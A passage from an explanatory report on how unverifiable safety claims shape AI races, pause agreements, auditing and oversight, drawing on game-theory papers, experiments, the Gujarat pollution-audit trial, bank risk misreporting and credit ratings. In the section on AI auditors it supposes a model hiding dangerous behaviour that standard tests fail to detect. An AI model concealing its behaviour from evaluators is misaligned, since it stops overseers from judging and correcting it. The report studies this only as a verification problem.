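| 0.15 | 10 − 6e^(−0.1L) | About 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 6.67 − 3.33e^(−0.15L) | Any lag |

Proposition 4 of the paper proves this pattern in general. Pacing fails at every lag when the hazard is low, holds up to some maximum lag when it is intermediate, and holds at any lag when it is high, because cheating is then not worthwhile even if nobody ever finds out. Joint racing remains a possible outcome at every lag, however, so shortening the lag can make pacing possible but doesn't ensure that firms choose it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

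The table also shows how an uncheckable assurance can do harm. In the model both firms know the hazard, but real developers would act on an estimate. Suppose the true hazard is 0.15 and the lag is 3, so well-informed firms could pace. If both believe an assurance that a new control has cut the hazard to 0.04, they race and face a hazard of 0.15 that pacing would have avoided entirely. Even if the control works as promised, they race and face a hazard of 0.04 instead of none. In that case the firms profit from racing, but people who share the disaster and not the profits are worse off. This is close to the climber's problem, except that failure is not certain and the firms have a safe alternative.

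The model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until release, which is a weak point. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack caused harm without being released. A hidden system could also speed up a company's own research, which would make cheating more profitable than the formulas suggest. But if it could cause a disaster from inside the company, the cheater would face the danger sooner, making cheating less attractive.

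### How fast news has to travel

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), written two months earlier, each firm can only advance at full speed or stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If the hazard is high enough and each firm can immediately see when its rival stops, racing until disaster is not a stable outcome, because each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too. The firms still take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

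When news is delayed, the rival of a firm that stops first keeps gaining on it, and the danger continues until the news arrives. In the paper's numerical example, if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average, the firms may either both race until disaster or both stop. With faster news, they always stop eventually. When monitoring is very fast, they overshoot the stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the remaining delay.

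Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can keep firms from stopping if they doubt each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops. Two firms that plan to stop at the same moment are then each tempted to wait and see whether the other does. When news is slow, the danger continues for a long time while they wait, which discourages waiting. Faster news shortens that time, so both wait and neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a quick response becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still.

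Under the paper's formulas, shortening the monitoring delay can first rule out cooperation and then make it possible again. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all, stopping together is possible with an average delay of 3 units of time. With a delay of 1, the firms always race until disaster. With a delay of half a unit, racing forever is no longer the only possible result. In this example, though, the reversal happens only if that chance is between about 7% and 12%. If it is higher, faster monitoring never rules out cooperation. The result is a reason for caution about small improvements in monitoring between deeply suspicious rivals, but a weak argument against monitoring in general.

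*Racing to Ruin* also qualifies the idea that greater danger encourages restraint. The idea holds when stopping removes the danger. If the systems already built remain dangerous after everyone stops, a firm faces that danger whatever it does next. A high but constant risk then makes the firm less cautious because it has less of a future to protect, which the paper calls a "nothing left to lose" effect. In this version of the model, the restraint on firms comes from how quickly the risk grows as they continue.

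### Less time to respond

The lags above are fixed or have a fixed average, but in a pause agreement between countries, the time available to respond may shrink even if every country complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, both of which agree to pause research on more capable AI. The paper is a preprint and its calibration is illustrative, with some inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and others assumed.

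The leader's *response window* is how long it has to respond before a cheating follower overtakes it. In the calibration, this window is 12 months at the start of the pause. It is longer than the follower's six-month lag because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and has less left to learn as it catches up.

Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that begins later has more chips and closes the gap faster. The window falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two years.

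A shorter window makes the agreement more expensive to protect, because inspectors need to find violations at a faster rate to have the same chance of catching them in time. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race openly. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with an open race, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring.

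On these assumptions, the cost reaches the limit in month 18.9. If both countries carry out the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Without this research, but with monitoring at half the cost, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a cheater couldn't catch up before the restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is workable even on the first day.

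These dates are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can never start. Gan also tries the risk levels of the underlying scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than start a race, so its threat to respond is not believable at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Deterrence is also weak protection, since even in the main example a country that cheated would succeed about 68% of the time.

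The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It requires only a fixed gap and growing computing power, so an agreement that also stopped that growth would stop the mechanism. Inspectors would then have to count chips as well as monitor research.

Gan's simulations also include a safety rule that limits the leader's risk in any one month. With no rival, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a follower racing, it raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up with a dangerous system of its own. This result also depends on the calibration, but it shows that a control that reduces risk for a single developer can still leave everyone less safe when there is a rival.

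### Promises with penalties

Developers could also make binding promises to each other. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe development costs money and is slower than unsafe development, which may end in a disaster that destroys the winner's gains.

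If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the formulas give three ranges for the risk of disaster. Below about 33%, unsafe development is better for both society and the developer because the benefits arrive sooner. Between about 33% and 78%, society would be better off with safe development, but developers don't choose it. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without outside pressure. A penalty on all unsafe work helps in the middle range but discourages useful innovation when the risk is low, and a regulator may not know which range applies.

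Han and colleagues propose an alternative in which developers choose whether to promise to work safely. If both developers promise, one that breaks its promise suffers a penalty that slows it down. A developer that never promised can take risks without a penalty. In their model of a short race, such promises lead to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk, whether the penalty comes from the other developer or from an institution.

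In the model, a developer can give a false assurance by promising safety and then working unsafely. The penalty deters this because the other developer or the institution sees the unsafe work and can respond in the next round. If nobody could see it, the false promise would go unpunished, and developers would be back in the market where safe and unsafe systems sell for the same price. The model therefore provides evidence for promises that others can check, but little support for purely voluntary ones.

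### What the models take for granted

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the firms know how the danger grows with capability. Real developers disagree enormously about this, as the exchange between Hunt and Yampolskiy showed. Two firms that could observe each other perfectly might still fail to pace if one thought the hazard was 0.15 and the other 0.04.

The models also assume that firms are rational and care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms counted some of society's losses as their own. But the models also give firms a strong reason to be careful, by assuming that every disaster ends their profits. The break-ins of 2026 did not put Anthropic or OpenAI out of business, and an accident that killed thousands of people might not do so either. If firms expect to survive the accidents they cause, the hazard that matters to them is close to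 zero, and under the formulas above they would race.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety progresses at a speed no firm can change. In practice, the same companies do much of the safety research. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.1, raising the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the tolerable lag from 2.36 to about 4.2. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain than the model suggests if firms that pace use the time for safety research. If racing firms move staff away from safety, the threshold rises more slowly and pacing becomes harder to restore.

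The models' results on transparency also seem to conflict. Transparency restores safety in the market for AI systems and helps firms to pace, but it makes the race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model more dangerous and can stop suspicious firms from halting together. Part of the conflict comes from differences in what transparency reveals. Customers learn whether a product is safe, pacing firms learn whether a rival has sped up, and the racing teams learn only how far apart they are.

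Showing rivals how close they are is much riskier if they cannot also see, in time to respond, when one of them speeds up. Firms that pace together are level with each other and know it, which is the most dangerous situation possible in Armstrong's model, where a team that cuts its safety wins before the other can react. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up soon has a rival racing against it, and knowing this can deter it.

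## Experiments with competitors, sellers and auditors

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back because it knows its rival would see it speed up and would race in response. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a simplified AI race.

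### A race with visible choices

Two players competed in each race. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

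Players who chose Unsafe risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Under these rules, a little risk-taking greatly raises a player's expected score. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe will tie and earn 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins with a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets 8.6.

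The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and at 90%. They chose it more often at 10%, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

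Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Such exploratory analysis is weaker evidence, because examining many relationships will turn up some by chance. Their most consistent finding was that players followed their rivals. In the fullest version of their analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

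The preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs playing more riskily than others throughout, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057). Differences between pairs may therefore explain part of the pattern.

The evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This result is not statistically significant if first-round choices are excluded. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with a lead.

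The rules may also have produced some of this effect. Since losers could not suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without risk and earn more in every remaining round. In reality, a developer's system can cause a disaster even if the developer never takes the lead.

Players could see their rival's last choice, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment shows how people react to visible risk-taking, not what they do when safety is hidden. Hiding the choices alone would not have been enough, because a player who saw a rival move one and a half steps would know the rival had chosen Unsafe. To test hidden safety, researchers would also have to delay news of a rival's progress, creating a monitoring lag, or let players make claims about their choices that the other player couldn't check.

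The result still gives some reason to care about visibility, because if people copy what they see, restraint can spread as well as risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han modeled the game with four strategies. Players can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy their rival. When the maximum risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, which they can't do without seeing each other's choices.

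Players in the experiment couldn't harm anyone outside the race, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore can't show whether players would have been more careful if their choices had endangered others.

### Sellers who know more than their buyers

Customers usually see much less than these players did. Economists call something a *credence good* if buyers cannot fully judge its quality even after buying it. Car repairs are a common example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the expensive new part.

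In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) set up markets of this kind with 936 students, who traded over 16 periods in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a low-quality or a high-quality treatment, and only the seller learned which. The low-quality treatment cost the seller 2 points and the high-quality one cost 6. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

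The researchers varied four features of the market, which gave 16 combinations:

- Under *liability*, sellers had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem.
- Under *verifiability*, buyers could see which quality they had received, and sellers had to charge the price of that quality. Buyers still didn't learn which quality they had needed.
- With *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but did not see how those sellers had treated anyone else.
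- With *competition*, buyers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose between them.

Standard theory predicts that a market with none of these features will collapse. A seller would always deliver the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Buyers would then get 5 points of value on average and pay at most 3, leaving the seller a profit of 1, less than the 1.6 for staying out.

According to the same theory, either liability or verifiability should fix this completely. Under verifiability, a seller could charge 6 for low quality and 10 for high quality. She would earn 4 from either and have no reason to deliver the wrong one.

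In practice, only liability worked. These are the results without reputation or competition:

| | Neither | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Buyers who needed high quality but got low | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |

Verifiability failed partly because sellers rarely chose prices that made both treatments equally profitable, which would have kept them honest. Only about 4% of their price offers did so. The most common offer was 6 for the low-quality treatment and 8 for the high-quality one, which gave the seller a profit of 4 on the low-quality treatment and 2 on the high-quality one.

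Even when high and low quality were equally profitable, sellers often provided high quality to buyers who needed only low. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer. For example, at prices of 4 for low quality and 8 for high, a seller earns 2 either way, but a buyer who needs only low quality earns 6 if given low quality and 2 if given high.

This finding is weaker evidence against checking AI safety claims than it may seem, because "verifiability" in the experiment meant only that buyers could confirm what the seller had delivered. This report has so far used the word more broadly, to include checking whether a system is safe enough. An AI customer in the same position as those buyers could confirm that the developer's advertised safety filter was running, but not that it blocked enough attacks.

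Liability in the experiment assumes very strong verification, because sellers could not provide an insufficient treatment. A real court would have to establish afterwards whether a treatment had been good enough. Dulleck and colleagues point out that this is often difficult, because a court cannot measure a patient's pain, for example, and the result may also depend on what the customer did. An AI developer could similarly blame an accident on the way a customer used its system.

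The experiment also tested reputation when customers rarely learn the whole truth. Without liability or verifiability, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63%, but sellers did not treat buyers any better, and 56% of those who needed high quality still got low quality. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made buyers too trusting. They note that reputation had much larger effects in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always detected cheating. This fits Akerlof's point about brand names, which protect customers only if failures become known.

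Competition cut prices by about two points and increased trade, but did not generally make sellers more honest. It also made verifiability more useful. When buyers could both choose between sellers and recognise them, people achieved 46% of the possible gains with verifiability and 14% without it. Every combination that included liability achieved at least 71%.

Adverse selection was slower and less complete than the theory predicts. With neither liability nor verifiability, 27% of sellers still provided the right treatment throughout, at their own expense. Buyers were also slow to leave this market, although they earned an average of 1 point per period in it and could have had 1.6 by staying out. Buyers who got an insufficient treatment traded in the next period 32% of the time, compared with 57% of the time for those who got a sufficient one.

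AI customers might learn even more slowly. The students saw their earnings after every period, so they knew at once when a treatment had failed. A customer may use an unsafe AI system for years before an accident happens, and the accident may harm someone else.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Customers who can't judge safety themselves may depend on an auditor, who also needs a reason to tell the truth. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

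Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

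However, nobody trusted the results, and the regulator barely used the reports because it thought they were inaccurate. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. Lenient auditors could also expect more business.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

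- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which averaged 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat measurements "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

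Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system. These showed how false the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below it. In the colleges' measurements, 59% of readings were above the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Their readings were 0.30 standard deviations too low on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that gap would be about twice the legal limit.

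The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and closed roughly 70% of the gap between reported and true readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported legal readings less often at the plants with the new system, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Even under the new system, auditors reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

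Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the estimate, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

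The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions but often remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports probably changed what plants did because the regulator was willing to act on them, and mainly where it punished severely.

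The trial cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without the backchecks. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

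### From smokestacks to AI models

The trial is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change their reports and the conduct of the companies they audit. AI auditors may face a similar conflict of interest if they depend on a developer for future work. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that payment must not depend on the findings would not remove that conflict, because a developer could pay a fixed fee and still choose a more lenient auditor next time.

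Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for textile plants, because a Gujarat auditor could measure a plant's pollution in about a day, whereas a deep AI audit takes months or years. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year so they have time to learn about the company.

The larger difficulty is that a smokestack reading has a correct value. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, and an auditor who reported half the true figure was wrong. Some AI claims also have a correct answer, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet, and a surprise inspection could expose an auditor who had never tried the connection.

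Often no one knows whether a judgement that a model is unlikely to work against its developer is correct. If an auditor is paid for matching a second team's findings, and that team cannot establish the truth, the payment rewards agreement rather than accuracy. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model is hiding dangerous behaviour but expect the second team to run the standard tests and find nothing. The auditor would then earn more by reporting that the model is safe.

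Random assignment and fixed fees do not require a known answer, so they might be easier to apply to such judgements. But the Gujarat trial combined them with backchecks, so it does not show how honest the auditors would have been without the backchecks.

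## Statistical evidence from banks and credit ratings

A bank's risk estimate is harder to check than a smokestack reading but easier to check than a judgement about an AI model. Nobody can measure the chance that a company will default on a loan next year, but someone with records of thousands of loans can later count the defaults and compare them with the banks' predictions. Economists have done this with loans covered by rules that let a bank hold less capital, and so lend more, if it reported less risk.

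### How a lower estimate frees capital

A bank funds its loans partly with *capital*, meaning its shareholders' money, and partly with deposits and other borrowing. Losses reduce the capital first, so regulators set a minimum. Under the 1988 Basel I agreement, a bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies, however risky the companies were. This gave banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who pay more interest.

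Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let a bank calculate its capital requirement from its own estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Supervisors had to approve the bank's models first, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

Suppose a bank estimates that a borrower has a 0.49% chance of default. Under the standard formula, it needs 5.85 in capital for every 100 of unsecured lending. If it reports 0.38% instead, it needs only 5.19. With 100 in capital, it can then lend 1,927 to such borrowers instead of 1,709, or almost 13% more.

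Misreporting and extra lending are separate effects. A bank that understates the risk of its existing loans has too little capital to absorb the losses, but the loans themselves are unchanged. If it uses the freed capital to make new loans, its potential losses also grow. Evidence of misreporting doesn't establish that the bank lent more because of it.

### What German banks reported

The best evidence on both effects comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022). Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in its data adopted the new approach, mainly because it was expensive to set up. Those banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and others whose requirements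 did not, and it reported estimates for both.

| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Actual default rate | 2.17% | 2.59% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks' estimates were too low where a low estimate saved them capital, and slightly too high where it didn't. The shortfall appeared in all five years, including the recovery after the financial crisis, so an unexpected recession cannot explain all of it. Banks also had to start with the portfolios where they had the best models and data, which should have made those estimates more accurate.

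The two groups of loans went to different companies, so the economists also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks estimated its chance of default to be 22% to 29% lower when the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold.

The bias was largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. Under the formula, a small cut in the estimated default rate reduces required capital much more for these borrowers than for risky ones. In the quarter of loans rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks held €1.90 in capital per €100 of unsecured lending in this group, and would have needed €6.10 if they had used the true default rate. Across all four groups, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76% more. Banks with less capital also tended to give lower estimates for the same company.

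Banks may also understate risk while reporting honestly. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win, so the winner's risk estimate will tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew the risk. However, the economists had to infer interest rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

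The paper does not accuse the banks of outright fraud. Banks didn't significantly lower their estimates for existing relationships after the switch. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The bias was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Banks may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to document, such as doubts about a company's managers.

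Supervisors had approved these models and still missed the problem, partly because they couldn't see the interest rates and assessed the models one at a time. A supervisor would need to follow about 21,000 loans for a year to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true default rate of 0.49% from a reported 0.38%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting the much larger bias in the safest group would take only about 600 loans. Both figures assume that defaults are independent. Defaults tend to come in waves, so the real numbers would be higher.

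### Trading losses and shared loans

Trading provides quicker feedback than lending. Each day, a bank estimates a trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed them 0.63 times a quarter on average. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often losses exceeded the estimates at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013.

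The method separates misreporting from risk-taking. A bank that makes riskier trades should report a larger potential loss, so its actual losses should exceed that figure no more often than before. Extra breaches therefore suggest that the reported figure was too low. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54.

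Regulators check these reports, and a bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. But the penalty comes later, and a bank short of capital now may expect to raise it more cheaply by then. Banks just over the limit had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank over the limit has already suffered many of the consequences of being caught, so it has less to lose from further breaches.

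Alternatively, some banks may have had poor models that failed in the crisis, just as their capital ran low. The economists allow for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks at once, and they think model quality is unlikely to change sharply at the five-breach limit. Still, most breaches occurred between 2007 and 2009, so a few badly prepared banks could strongly influence the results.

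Another way to detect bias is to compare what different banks report about the same loan. Groups of banks often share a large loan, and each must estimate the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. In an earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), they found that low-capital and high-capital banks' estimates differed by up to one percentage point. For a typical loan, a gap that size could change the required capital by about a third.

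The pattern also held when Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual attitude to risk, so it probably isn't explained by low-capital banks being more optimistic. Their estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that those banks left out information they had.

The bias may not be widespread, though. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that they disagreed widely about default risk, but that only a few gave systematically high or low estimates. The studies also differ on where the bias is greatest. In Germany it was greatest for the safest borrowers, while in the American data low-capital banks understated risk most for risky borrowers. Each study explains its pattern by the shape of the capital formula. Because the same formula can explain opposite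 results, these patterns are weaker evidence of motive than the link between low capital and low estimates.

Banks can also lower their reported risk by choosing a different method, without entering a false number. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk depends on choices such as the simulation technique and how much past data a bank uses. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

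### Whether banks lent more

Of these studies, only the German one tests for extra lending. The 45 banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to the other banks. That comparison isn't convincing alone, because the 45 were much larger and may have grown faster for other reasons. But within the same banks, lending grew about 8% more in portfolios that had moved to the new approach than in those that had not. The result held when the economists compared loans to the same company.

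Most of the capital saving came from the banks' own estimates. The new rules were meant to reduce requirements slightly, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting them. For loans still under the old rules, the new formula would have cut the average risk weight, which determines the required capital, from 61.6% to 59.0%. Loans already under the new rules had an average risk weight of 49.0%, although more of them defaulted.

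This is reasonably good evidence that banks expanded because regulators accepted their risk models. It doesn't show how much they would have expanded with accurate models, since even an accurate estimate lowers the capital requirement for a very safe borrower. A bank may also have sought approval first for the business it most wanted to expand. And some of the 9% may be lending that large banks took from smaller ones, in which case total lending rose by less.

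Lending increased most to companies the banks rated as safe, whose risk they understated the most. The new loans were at least as risky as loans made under the old rules, and the banks had less capital to cover them. More lending is not harmful in itself, and Behn and colleagues do not weigh its benefits against the added risk.

Regulators have since limited how much banks can gain from a low risk estimate. The Basel III reforms set a higher minimum for estimated default risk and limit how far a bank's models can reduce its total requirement. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models, with more than 200 on-site examinations. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favours simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital against a bank's total assets regardless of their risk. A bank cannot reduce that requirement by understating its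 risk, but it again has a reason to prefer risky loans.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors in mortgage securities relied on rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P to judge the risk. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities, then bundled many of those securities into *collateralised debt obligations*, or CDOs. A CDO is divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after those below it are wiped out, so agencies often gave the top tranche their best rating, AAA.

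The bank that issued a CDO paid for its rating and could take its business to another agency, so rating agencies had a conflict of interest much like that of the pollution auditors in Gujarat. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. According to a working version of the paper, AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. CDOs with small AAA tranches under the model got the largest upward adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

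Securities backed by home loans made up 64% of all downgrades of bundled securities in 2007 and 2008. CDOs built from other securities accounted for 42% of write-downs at financial institutions worldwide. By October 2008, Citigroup, the insurer AIG and Merrill Lynch had together written off more than $93 billion on these CDOs.

Researchers disagree about how much the payment system was to blame. One theory is that issuers shopped around and used only the most favourable ratings. If so, tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have defaulted less often than tranches rated by only one of them. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that they defaulted more often, and that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. These findings suggest that shopping wasn't the whole explanation, but agencies that lower their standards to match a competitor are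 still responding to issuers' freedom to choose who rates them.

The agencies' models could also have failed without any conflict of interest. Suppose a CDO contains ten securities, each with a 10% chance of default, and its AAA tranche loses money only if at least five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.16%. If a fall in house prices would make all ten default together, the chance is 10%. An agency that underestimated how closely defaults were linked could badly underestimate the AAA tranche's risk even if it assessed every security correctly. The upward adjustments in Griffin and Tang's data added to the errors of an already weak model.

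Ratings probably led to more risky lending as well, but the evidence is less direct than the evidence from Germany. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) describes how CDOs used lower-rated securities to create new AAA ones, and so played a key role in the growth of such securities between 2004 and 2007. Without the AAA ratings, many investors would presumably have bought less. But there was no comparable market with accurate ratings, so nobody can say how many of the underlying loans lenders would have made anyway.

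### Why AI is harder to check

Loan defaults are common enough to count. The German data contain almost 300,000 yearly loan records, and about 7,400 of them were followed by a default within a year. A catastrophic AI failure, however, may happen once or never. Suppose a developer claims that each of its systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure per year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten systems would have to run for about 30 years to give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Developers replace their models far sooner, and the first failure would be the kind of disaster the estimate was meant to help prevent.

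Smaller AI failures, such as harmful requests that get past a filter, are easier to count. A developer could predict how often they will happen, and others could compare the prediction with the results. But using small failures to estimate the risk of catastrophic ones requires assumptions about how failures combine. The rating agencies got this step wrong for CDOs, although they had far more data on individual mortgages than anyone has on dangerous AI systems.

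The German lending figures also cannot predict how much more an AI developer would build if people accepted its safety claims. A formula allowed banks to lend more when their risk estimates were lower. An AI developer benefits less directly, when customers, investors and regulators believe its safety claims.

Finally, German banks must report every loan of €1.5 million or more to the central bank, including those that go bad, so the German economists' data did not depend on what the banks chose to disclose. By contrast, the counts of AI break-ins in 2026 came largely from the developers' searches of their own records.

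## Engineering failures behind trusted safety controls

AI developers can search their own records and decide what to publish. After a fatal accident, however, investigators can often obtain design documents, internal test results and testimony, and so learn what people did while they still trusted a control that later failed. The table compares five well-known cases on the same four questions, ordered from strongest to weakest support for the claim that trust in a control led people to take more risk.

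| Case | What people trusted | Who could have checked it | What they did because of it | What exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 (1985–87) | Software that would prevent a radiation overdose | The manufacturer, and hospitals to a limited extent | Left out hardware protections and kept treating patients after injuries | A hospital physicist reproduced the overdose |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018–19) | Pilots who would correct a fault within four seconds | Boeing, and a regulator with incomplete information | Approved and flew a design that one faulty sensor could upset | Two crashes |
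| Deepwater Horizon (2010) | A device that would cut the drill pipe and seal the well | The companies and the regulator | Drilled in deep water, and perhaps took more risks with the well | A blowout |
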